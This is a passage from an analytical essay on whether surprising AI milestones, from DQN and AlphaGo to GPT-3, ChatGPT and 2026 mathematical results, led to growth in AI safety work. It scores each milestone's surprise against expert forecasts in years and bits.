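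The business press saw the system's generality as a plausible reason for Google to buy DeepMind, which had about 50 employees and nothing to sell. Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) treated the Atari paper as the best available clue to what Google was paying for, and noted that the researchers had not needed to tell the program how to play each game. It grouped the purchase with similar efforts at Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, Murray Shanahan, a robotics professor at Imperial College London, pointed to a more ordinary use for DeepMind's techniques, helping Google mine its enormous stores of data.

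The nearest thing to a safety response also came from the sale, when DeepMind reportedly made Google agree to set up an ethics and safety board. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what could have worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on one.

Google's AI ethics board probably had little to do with DeepMind's Atari results. *Google's new AI ethics board might save humanity from extinction* (Currier, 2014), a repost of a Huffington Post article, quotes Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, calling AI the "number 1 risk for this century". Legg had said this in a 2011 interview, more than two years before the Atari paper. DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI and already thought it dangerous, so DQN can't have caused their alarm. At most, it made their company valuable enough to impose conditions on a buyer. Google did not announce who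 sat on the board, so it is hard to say whether the board led to any safety work.

### Did AlphaGo's method matter more than the game?

AlphaGo was narrower than DQN's method in that it played only one board game. Whether observers saw it as progress towards general AI depended on how much they knew about how it worked.

In March 2016, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen made the clearest contemporary case that AlphaGo was important, in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* Nielsen thought the important question was whether AlphaGo's techniques, unlike Deep Blue's, would be useful for anything else. Commentators were stressing that Go is harder than chess and that the win had come about ten years early, but he thought neither point settled that question.

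Nielsen first considers how a program judges whether a position is good. Deep Blue's programmers wrote that judgement by hand, combining more than 8,000 factors. For example, a rook lost some value if a pawn of its own colour stood in front of it, but less if the pawn could move aside by capturing something. This knowledge was all about chess, so it didn't help with other problems.

Nobody managed to write such a formula for Go. Strong players say that a position has "good shape" but can't reduce this to rules. DeepMind got around the problem in three steps:

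1. A neural network studied 150,000 games by good human players and learned to predict their moves.
2. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and the training process adjusted it to win more often. By then it could play like a decent amateur.
3. To judge a position, AlphaGo had the network play the game on from there against itself and estimated how often each side would win. It combined these estimates with a search through possible moves.

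AlphaGo learned something like a good player's intuition from examples and practice. Nielsen pointed out that DeepMind's Atari-playing system had learned patterns in 49 games in a similar way, and that in 2015 another group had built a network that could repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh. He saw AlphaGo as the "leading edge" of this broader development rather than as a revolution in itself.

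Nielsen also warned against concluding that general AI was close on the grounds that computers could already do logic, could now do intuition, and had nothing else left to master. "Intuition" covers many different mental abilities, and success at some of them is weak evidence of success at the others. Neural networks also had odd weaknesses. Researchers could make one misread a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice.

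Nielsen's main prediction has held up well. He wondered whether computers might soon learn the judgement that goes into writing stories or mathematical proofs, and they have since written both. The language models that did this do not descend directly from AlphaGo, but they too rely on learned judgement.

Other writers looked mainly at what AlphaGo could do. The Christian Science Monitor's *What AlphaGo's win could mean*, an editorial from the same month, said that AlphaGo "was designed to do one thing" and that general AI was a long way off. The editors did expect AI to threaten routine office jobs, and they mentioned worries about stock-trading programs whose strategies people could not understand. But they had no reason to connect a Go program with humans losing control of AI.

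Both readings were reasonable, but Nielsen's took several paragraphs to explain, while anyone could see that AlphaGo only played Go. An explanation that long will mostly reach people who already follow the subject, which fits the weak response to AlphaGo outside the small group who were already concerned.

### AlphaFold 2 as a tool for biology

AlphaFold 2 may have been more useful than any other system on the list at the time of its release, yet hardly anyone took it as a sign of general AI. The reaction in November 2020 was about biology. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the results, told *Nature* that the system would change medicine, research and bioengineering.

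Biologists could admire AlphaFold 2's design without expecting the program to do anything besides predict protein structures. It used some of the same components as language models, but DeepMind built it around facts about proteins. For example, it compared a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, because parts that change together over evolution often touch each other in the folded shape.

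AlphaFold 2 and the tools that followed it eventually led to some safety work, but within biology. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed voluntary commitments intended to keep their research from helping anyone make a biological weapon. That was more than three years after AlphaFold 2, and the newer design tools probably did more to prompt the commitments.

### What GPT-3 showed people who looked closely

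GPT-3 was the first of these systems that people could see doing many different tasks. Earlier language programs usually needed more training for each new task, but a user could give GPT-3 a few examples in ordinary text and it would try to continue the pattern.

GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, could already pick up a task from a few examples, though it did the task badly. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) discusses a 2019 test in which researchers typed five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth English sentence on its own. GPT-2 answered in French, but the translation was terrible, perhaps worse than looking up each word in a dictionary. Some people saw a bad translation program, but Amodei, who helped lead the work, saw a program that had inferred the task from five examples, although nobody had built it to translate.

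Amodei was most surprised that GPT-3 could write simple programs in Python, a programming language. OpenAI had not tried to teach it this. It learned from the Python that happened to make up between 0.1% and 1% of the text OpenAI had collected from the web. Amodei concluded that a larger model trained on more code would be much better at programming.

Amodei told these stories in 2023, after events had proved him right. His description from March 2022 is better evidence because it predates ChatGPT. He told the Future of Life Institute that such models were "very general" because a person could raise any topic and get a reply, though possibly a nonsensical or offensive one. He also said that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew, even though their next-word prediction improved steadily. A model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) always failed to add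 two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the answer right 70 to 80% of the time.

The public response to GPT-3 was modest. In July 2020, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes. Critics soon called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they put words together by probability without understanding them.

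One person's account shows how easily GPT-3 could make someone less worried. In *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, Guzey recalls watching a video in 2020 that argued GPT-3 was storing its training text and blending pieces of it. The video strengthened his belief that neural networks were not real intelligence. He changed his mind only in 2022, after trying OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and an early version of GPT-4.

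In 2009, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, said that human-level AI might be thousands of years off. In his December 2023 essay *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, once he saw the evidence, and took a temporary post at OpenAI to study how theoretical computer science could help with AI safety. People ridiculed him, claiming that GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. Aaronson doesn't say that GPT-3 alone convinced him, but the ridicule suggests that it was a large part of the reason.

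### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic is the new safety organisation with the strongest link to GPT-3. Several of its founders helped build the model and left OpenAI within about seven months of its release. Their reasons for leaving are harder to establish than the dates, because almost all the detailed accounts came later.

Little evidence survives from 2020 itself. In August of that year, Tom Brown, a lead author of the GPT-3 paper and later an Anthropic founder, gave a talk about the model. According to a summary of the recording, Brown (2020) called for "public goods" research into making such models robust and interpretable (so that people can work out what happens inside them). The summary's writer already knew about Anthropic, but the talk took place before its founders left OpenAI. The talk is the best contemporary evidence that someone who had just built GPT-3 thought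 it warranted safety research.

On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were leaving for a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". OpenAI did not mention a disagreement over safety, but a company would be unlikely to do so when announcing a departure. Outsiders suspected that safety was involved. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left.

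In their later explanations, the founders agreed that general ability was important. In 2022, Amodei described Anthropic to the Future of Life Institute as a bet on "scaling plus safety", where scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In July 2023 he said that the group had formed "in the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). It formed around the beliefs that models would keep improving with more computing power and that computing power alone would not give them good values.

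Dario Amodei gave a fuller account in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said Anthropic's founders had noticed in 2019 and 2020 that larger models got better at "all kinds of cognitive tasks". They thought that if this continued, the technology would affect whole economies and national security, and OpenAI's leaders did not seem to be taking those consequences seriously enough. Another founder says in Anthropic's recorded conversation that with GPT-3 "we could see it in front of us in 2020", and that the group feared reaching a "point of no return" if it did nothing.

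But general ability does not explain why they had to leave. In Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), Amodei says that the disagreements about safety were real but not enough to make him leave, and that he left because he no longer trusted the people in charge.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation that To Vima republished in 2026 traces the conflict back several years. Amodei considered quitting around 2017, when colleagues discussed selling advanced AI to the governments of nuclear powers, including Russia and China. Later he fought with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, over who could work on language models and felt that Altman played down his contributions. By March 2020, two months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3, relations were so bad that Altman had the executives write reviews of one another. At the end of the year, when Altman asked him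 to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman.

The founders had also cared about safety long before GPT-3. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In an interview with Stanford's business school (introduced by McDowell, 2026), Daniela Amodei said the group was "running towards something versus running away from something". She described a company with safety and responsibility at its centre and did not mention GPT-3 as the cause.

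All of these people have reasons to favour one version. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and staff, and a split over principle makes a better founding story than one over job titles. But the accounts are compatible. GPT-3 can explain why the group agreed on what to build and thought it urgent, while the quarrel explains why they did not build it at OpenAI. If they had got on better with Altman and Brockman, they might have done much of the same safety research at OpenAI, where it would not have shown up in a count of new organisations.

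GPT-3 also made a separate organisation practical. The team had produced a famous result, which must have helped when Amodei told the investor Anjney Midha that he needed about $500 million to get started.

The evidence linking GPT-3 to new safety organisations is thinner outside Anthropic. Conjecture, a London company that opened in 2022 to work on AI safety, has a fairly direct link. Its co-founder Connor Leahy had helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed in July 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center began with mostly theoretical work, so his departure from OpenAI is the only obvious connection. For most of the other technical organisations that opened in 2021 and 2022, the evidence for a link is that they opened soon after GPT-3 was released.

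### A system that researchers could study

The founders' accounts suggest that generality matters because a general system gives safety researchers something to work on. The usual explanation is that generality frightens people.

Before language models, researchers who worried about advanced AI had to reason about systems that did not exist. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that this had changed in the previous few years because models now had some of the properties that worried people about future AI. They were open-ended, unpredictable and better than people at a few things, so researchers could run experiments on them. When models suddenly became able to do arithmetic, for instance, researchers had a small example of how a more powerful system might change quickly and without warning.

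A Go program gives safety researchers much less to study. It can't express opinions about ethics or lie to anyone, so they can examine how it plays but not whether it understands what people want.

According to Anthropic's founders, one reason they had built larger language models was that they wanted to train AI on people's judgements of its answers, and earlier models weren't capable enough to benefit. OpenAI's safety team did some of the work on scaling. Critics say this "safety" research mostly made AI more powerful. One of Anthropic's founders admits that he was reluctant to leave OpenAI partly because he did not know whether another AI company would be good for the world.

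If this explanation is right, GPT-3 could have increased technical safety research without alarming anyone new, because people who were already worried could now run experiments. This would also help explain why policy organisations did not grow at the same time, since policy researchers gain much less from experimenting on a language model.

### Generality without fame, and fame without generality

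Judging by GPT-3, technical safety work can grow even when only a few well-placed people recognise how general a system is. Governments are harder to reach this way, since ministers in 2020 had little reason to know what a language model was.

Even among researchers, a system that looked general did not always set off growth in safety work. Amodei says GPT-2 convinced him, but he stayed at OpenAI for almost two more years, and new technical organisations did not become common until 2021. DQN's method also looked general to specialists, including Open Philanthropy's advisers, but no wave of new groups followed.

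How much a system changes what people believe AI can do may matter more than how general it is. DeepSeek R1 could do far more than GPT-3, but by 2025 people already knew that a chatbot could write, reason and code.

None of the narrow systems clearly set off lasting growth in safety work. The best counterexample would be Mythos, a general model that worried regulators only because it was good at breaking into software. A narrow danger can evidently prompt quick action when it threatens something a particular official is responsible for, but it is too soon to know whether the action will last.

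### Does a chat window exaggerate?

One objection is that ChatGPT looked more general than it was because people talked to it. A person who discusses law, poetry and medicine fluently usually knows something about all three, so people assume the same of a fluent machine. Even a program as simple as ELIZA had this effect on some users, who confided in it although it understood nothing. Guzey now thinks he made this mistake with GPT-4. He recommends an essay that compares chatbots to psychics, whose listeners supply most of the meaning themselves.

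Guzey cried when he first used GPT-4 in November 2022, and by January he had decided to devote himself to alignment. By September 2023 he had lost interest. He had found that ChatGPT would not follow a simple instruction to keep trying after a failure, and he later pointed to models that could not correctly compare 9.9 and 9.11. He also lists reasons to distrust his new view, including that he had spent months around OpenAI without finding a way to join. Some of his examples are also less convincing now that language models prove famous theorems.

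The objection is plausible for the public and for politicians, who mostly knew language models from chatting with them. Even if they overestimated ChatGPT, its apparent generality could still explain the response, because a mistaken impression can change policy as easily as a correct one. The response might not last as long, though, if other people lose interest when the impression fades, as Guzey did.

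Fluent conversation is a weaker explanation for why GPT-3 appeared general. OpenAI did not release it as a chatbot, and its builders did not judge it mainly by conversation. They were impressed by its attempts at translation, addition and computer code, where a fluent answer can still be wrong. The answers often were wrong, but Amodei cared more that a single model, trained only to predict text, could attempt all of these tasks, and that larger versions did better at them.

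## Surprise compared with expert forecasts

A system can change what people believe about AI only if it does something they did not expect. Most people never write their expectations down, but competitors in forecasting contests and researchers who answer surveys do, so their forecasts can be used to judge how surprising a milestone was without relying on memory. If surprise drives safety work, that work should grow most after the milestones that forecasters got most wrong.

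### Measuring surprise in years and in bits

The simpler measure is how many years before the median forecast a milestone was reached. It is easy to understand but ignores how confident the forecasters were. A milestone reached in 2025 should greatly surprise someone who forecast 2030, give or take one year, but should hardly surprise someone who gave a margin of fifteen years.

The other measure uses *p*, the probability that forecasters gave the event in advance. The unit is the bit:

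surprise in bits = log₂(1/*p*)

A coin landing heads has a probability of 50% and carries 1 bit of surprise. Each halving of the probability adds a bit, so an event at 25% carries 2 bits and an event at 12.5% carries 3. An event at 2.3% carries about 5.4 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.023), slightly more than five heads in a row.

Any exact test score is improbable, so *p* should be the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. With this definition, a perfectly calibrated forecaster averages about 1.4 bits of surprise, because real results should fall evenly across the percentiles of a good forecast. A surprise of 1 or 2 bits is therefore normal, while 4 or 5 bits suggests that the forecaster misunderstood something.

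Both measures need a forecast, and there are few for the early milestones. The best-known prediction for computer chess came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, who wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the world champion almost forty years later. Open Philanthropy left Watson off its 2016 list because Watson had impressed television viewers more than researchers. AlexNet can at least be compared with a trend. The yearly improvement on its image-recognition test was usually about 3 percentage points, according to Karnofsky, and in 2012 it was 9.4, or roughly three years' worth of progress.

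### How surprising was AlphaGo?

People often say that AlphaGo beat expectations by ten years. This figure comes mainly from two 2014 estimates. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a machine victory over the best players was perhaps ten years away. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. By these estimates, AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol came about eight years early.

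Other people who followed computer Go expected programs to reach AlphaGo's level sooner. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, collected several of their views after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan Hui. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go to 2015, so AlphaGo arrived about a year later than he forecast. Brundage pointed out that nobody had properly surveyed Go experts, and he thought people had picked out the most pessimistic quotation.

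Brundage also questioned whether the past trend was a suitable baseline. For decades, small teams with modest computers had written most Go programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs needed more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the top-ranked player in 2017. DeepMind had far more hardware and staff than any of those teams, and a fair forecast would have allowed for that. At a gathering of game AI experts about a year earlier, people had generally agreed that a company like Google could speed up progress. Brundage accepted that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the old trend, but it was not obvious that it was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, because hardly anyone had tried to model one. Karnofsky reached a similar view in May 2016, calling it "debatable" whether the result should have surprised anyone,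 given the investment and hardware.

This argument explains the jump but is less reassuring than it sounds. If a rich company can reach a milestone several years early whenever it decides to, forecasts that assume small teams will be too slow in other areas as well. Karnofsky himself raised this problem with surveys, worrying that researchers who gave quick guesses about advanced AI were extrapolating from past progress without allowing for the money and people then pouring into the field.

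By the time of the match, most of the surprise had gone. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and those on Metaculus, a rival site, gave it 64%. A win at 65% carries 0.6 bits of surprise, less than the 1 bit of a coin toss. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, had put the chance at about 20%, which would make the surprise 2.3 bits. Neither site's figure is for superforecasters alone, so he may be right about some of them. The January announcement of the win over Fan Hui did surprise the Metaculus crowd, but their question covered only 2016, and a person could expect a breakthrough soon without expecting it that year.

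Tens of millions of people watched an event that informed forecasters had thought more likely than not. The viewers were probably much more surprised than the forecasters, but nobody collected probability estimates from viewers.

### Minerva and the Mathematical Olympiad

The record of forecasts is better for mathematics, largely because of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the three young researchers who had advised Karnofsky. In August 2021 his research group started a contest, with a $5,000 prize pool per question, to forecast the best AI scores on four tests over the next four years. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems his group had compiled. The best AI score on it was then 6.9%. At least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was far beyond what AI could do.

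The professional forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022, Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, about the level predicted for three years later. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) shows that this result was far out in the tail of the June 2022 forecast.

A single deadline is a poor way to measure surprise when progress comes in jumps. Minerva happened to come out on the day the forecast fell due. If Google had released it a day later, the record at the deadline would still have been around 7%, and the forecasts would have looked too optimistic.

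Still, the forecasters had been overconfident as well as wrong about the date. The contest's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which could have made them look more confident than they were, but Steinhardt had two other forecasts without this problem. Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster, had published his own prediction. He wrote afterwards that, even with no limits on what he could enter, he would very likely have put less than a 5% chance on a score that high, which corresponds to more than 4 bits of surprise. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva reached around the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early.

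Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge from school to professional level. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Abilities had grown faster than expected and robustness more slowly, which is close to what people in AI safety feared. Steinhardt ended the post by hoping for more work on safety and alignment. One reader replied that it had made them "feel more doomy about AI risk" than any other post on the site that year. Another was surprised that the Metaculus forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had hardly moved.

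The Olympiad result was an even bigger surprise. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's first questions to come due. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to the gold-level performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. That corresponds to 5.4 bits of surprise for superforecasters and 3.5 bits for experts.

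| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. So their low forecasts for AI do not come from a general tendency to underestimate technology.

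As with Olympiad gold, AI progress outpaced forecasts on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take expert mathematicians days. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for the end of that year's FrontierMath score was out of date before the year began. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, when the previous record was 2%.

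No one has traced any growth in safety work to these results. For Minerva, this is weak evidence of no effect, because ChatGPT came out five months later and would have hidden any slower effect. The Olympiad result is more informative because specialists had given it low odds in writing, the news was public, and the safety field had money and staff. The result did bring a response in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the results shocked mathematicians and that some who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone began to try them.

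### ChatGPT was close to what forecasters expected

On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva's release, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those dates.

Steinhardt's forecasts held up. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6% by a version of GPT-4 with extra training, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. He had given a 59% chance to a score at least that high, so the surprise was 0.8 bits. GPT-4 also set the record on MMLU, with a score at his 66th percentile, a surprise of 1.6 bits. The average of 1.2 bits is slightly below the 1.4 that a perfect forecaster would expect. The Metaculus crowd did a little better than he did.

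Two questions are a small sample, as Steinhardt says, and some forecasters did worse. The professional forecasters in his original contest again greatly underestimated progress on MMLU. The tournament's superforecasters gave probabilities of only 7% and 9% to the MMLU and MATH scores that models reached by 2024. But someone who had paid attention to Minerva and made numerical forecasts for the next year had no reason to be astonished by GPT-4's test scores.

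Nobody had forecast the reaction to ChatGPT, and it surprised even OpenAI's staff. The forecasting contests covered only scores, so they could not measure this surprise. ChatGPT's ability may have been a 1-bit surprise and its popularity a 5-bit surprise.

This makes ChatGPT nearly the opposite of the Olympiad result. Specialists should have found it less surprising, yet governments acted within months. A supporter of the surprise theory could reply that forecasters had already updated their expectations in July 2022, when Minerva came out, and that ChatGPT only made everyone else aware of the progress. That is probably right, but it implies that a large surprise among forecasters produced no visible growth until many more people shared it.

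### What surveys of researchers recorded

Forecasting contests attract people who like forecasting. Surveys reach more ordinary AI researchers, who are the likeliest recruits for technical safety work.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which first appeared in shorter form in 2014, was the best available survey from before AlphaGo. Its median respondent gave a date between 2040 and 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in May and June 2016, a couple of months after the match with Lee Sedol, and the date for an even chance was 2061. They set a harder test, in which unaided machines had to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the later date does not show that AlphaGo had made researchers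 more relaxed. The figures also provide no evidence that it had alarmed them.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports similar results from a late 2019 survey, with an even chance by 2060. It also reports new forecasts from some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change could easily be due to chance.

Expert forecasts moved most after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues asked almost identical questions in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the later answers. Between the two surveys, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of such machines moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060, in the previous six years, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey* (2023). The forecast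 date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

It is unclear whether researchers changed their forecasts because AI had become more capable or because public attention to it had suddenly grown. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys, but the same period also included the pause letter, the extinction statement and months of headlines.

Some details suggest that the forecasts changed because AI had become more capable. AI Impacts reports that most forecasts for particular tasks also moved earlier, some by a long way. The forecast date for an AI system to write a bestselling novel moved to around 2030, cutting the expected wait by more than half. Respondents expected the full automation of AI research a quarter of a century earlier than the 2022 group had. Language models had visibly improved at writing and coding in the meantime, so it makes sense that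 these forecasts changed.

The timing, however, suggests that researchers were not tracking capability closely, since they should then have changed their forecasts earlier and more gradually. GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and several stronger versions of AlphaGo all arrived between 2016 and 2022, yet the forecast date moved by only one year. It then moved by thirteen years in about sixteen months, while test scores were rising roughly as Steinhardt and Metaculus had predicted. The most likely explanation combines inattention with real progress. Most AI researchers specialise, and someone who works on medical images has no particular reason to follow how language models score on competition mathematics. ChatGPT drew their attention to advances in capability, some of them several years old.

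The figures are sensitive to survey method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that answers to expert surveys often depend on how a question is framed, who chooses to reply, and what number respondents already have in mind. Framing had a large effect in 2023, when respondents gave 2047 for machines that could do every task but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. That 69-year gap is five times the shift that needs explaining. However, the wording was nearly the same in both years, and the date for all occupations also came forward, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

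The median respondent in 2023 put a 5% chance on advanced AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as in 2022 and 2016. Researchers expected the technology thirteen years sooner than before, but they were no more pessimistic about where it would lead. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its tournament, where participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Surprise seems to change people's views on when advanced AI will arrive much more easily than their views on whether it is dangerous, and people need to believe it is both near and dangerous to change careers.

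### The surprises of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was a modest surprise by the best estimate, although it alarmed bank regulators on two continents. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models can exploit a known software flaw, into one index and compares Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which drew no comparable reaction, was about 3 months ahead.

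The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos gave the maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that most internet devices use, one minor flaw and four false alarms. Britain's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Others doubt that it was ahead of any trend except Anthropic's own. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a calculation by Ramez Naam in which Mythos only moved Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt questions whether it means anything.

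Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, thinks much of this dispute is beside the point. Even if the model was on trend, people had not been paying attention to AI and computer security, and Mythos made them notice what was already happening. Wiblin argues that society's response should depend on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, not on whether the latest one is above or below the trend line. Regulators acted in line with this argument, since a bank has the same weaknesses to fix whether the ability to exploit them arrives 7 months early or on trend.

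The year's mathematical proofs are at the other extreme. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the quarter of the panel expecting the fastest progress put the chance at 81%, and the quarter expecting the slowest put it at 30%. OpenAI's agents settled one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

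These forecasts covered fifteen years, so they must be converted to a chance for the first year. If the chance were the same every year, 81% by 2040 would mean about 10% in the first year, and 30% would mean a little over 2%. On this rough assumption, success in the first year carried about 3 bits of surprise for the optimists and more than 5 for the sceptics. Both groups probably thought success was more likely in later years, in which case the true surprise was larger.

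On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000 each. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which weakens the objection that AI is good only at searching for exceptions. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of mathematicians' first impressions, Tim Santens said he had thought one result, a partial form of the Riemann hypothesis on the distribution of prime numbers, was "complete science fiction". Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the full hypothesis.

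djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes how fast this happened. A few years ago people were mocking the best models because they could not reliably multiply numbers, and in the middle of 2025 the big news was that AI had matched the best high-school students at the Olympiad. Then, within a few months of 2026, dozens of open problems fell to AI or to people who relied heavily on it. The writer knows of no precedent in the history of science and thinks the nearest comparison is with Go players after AlphaGo, with the difference that Go players can still play each other. A theorem stays proved, and nobody needs to prove it again.

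Even professional forecasters underestimated AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its writer made in mid-January. The prediction about how long a software task AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March. Another, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, seemed wrong some months later, but the writer checked and found this less clear-cut.

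So far the proofs have moved a few mathematicians towards AI safety and made many more worry about their profession. The change of mind that has drawn the most attention came from outside mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a popular technology podcast, explains why he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

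Patel treats AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of what it could do in AI research. In mathematics, AI became superhuman at well-defined problems with checkable answers by being persistent and connecting ideas from different fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new areas of research. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians settle conjectures as a means to understanding. AI companies just want changes that make their models better, whether or not anyone understands why, and they can check for improvement by running experiments. If AI can solve problems in machine learning as it has in mathematics, he argues, AI progress will speed up.

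The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to AI research, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing an idea for training a large model can take a great deal. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast two weeks later, had seen the same proofs. He gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, put the chance above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

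### Whose surprise matters

Put side by side, the size of the surprise and the growth in safety work have little to do with each other.

| Milestone | How surprising it was | Growth in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Almost 30 years late by an early forecast | None within two years |
| Watson | Little surprise among researchers | None linked to it |
| AlexNet | About three years' usual progress in one | None directly linked to it |
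| DQN | Impressive to specialists, with no forecast to score | Other causes at work |
| AlphaGo | From a year late to eight years early; 0.6 bits on the eve of the match | No clear rise within two years |
| GPT-3 | No forecast to score; researchers' long-range dates hardly moved | Sharp rise in technical organisations |
| AlphaFold 2 | No forecast to score | None linked to it |
| Minerva | Three years early; over 4 bits for one leading forecaster | Impossible to separate from ChatGPT |
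| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 1 bit for the best-informed; 2 to 4 bits in the 2022 tournament | Strong, mainly in government and policy |
| DeepSeek R1 | Small in ability, large for investors | None traced to it so far |
| Olympiad gold | 3.5 bits for experts, 5.4 for superforecasters | None traced to it so far |
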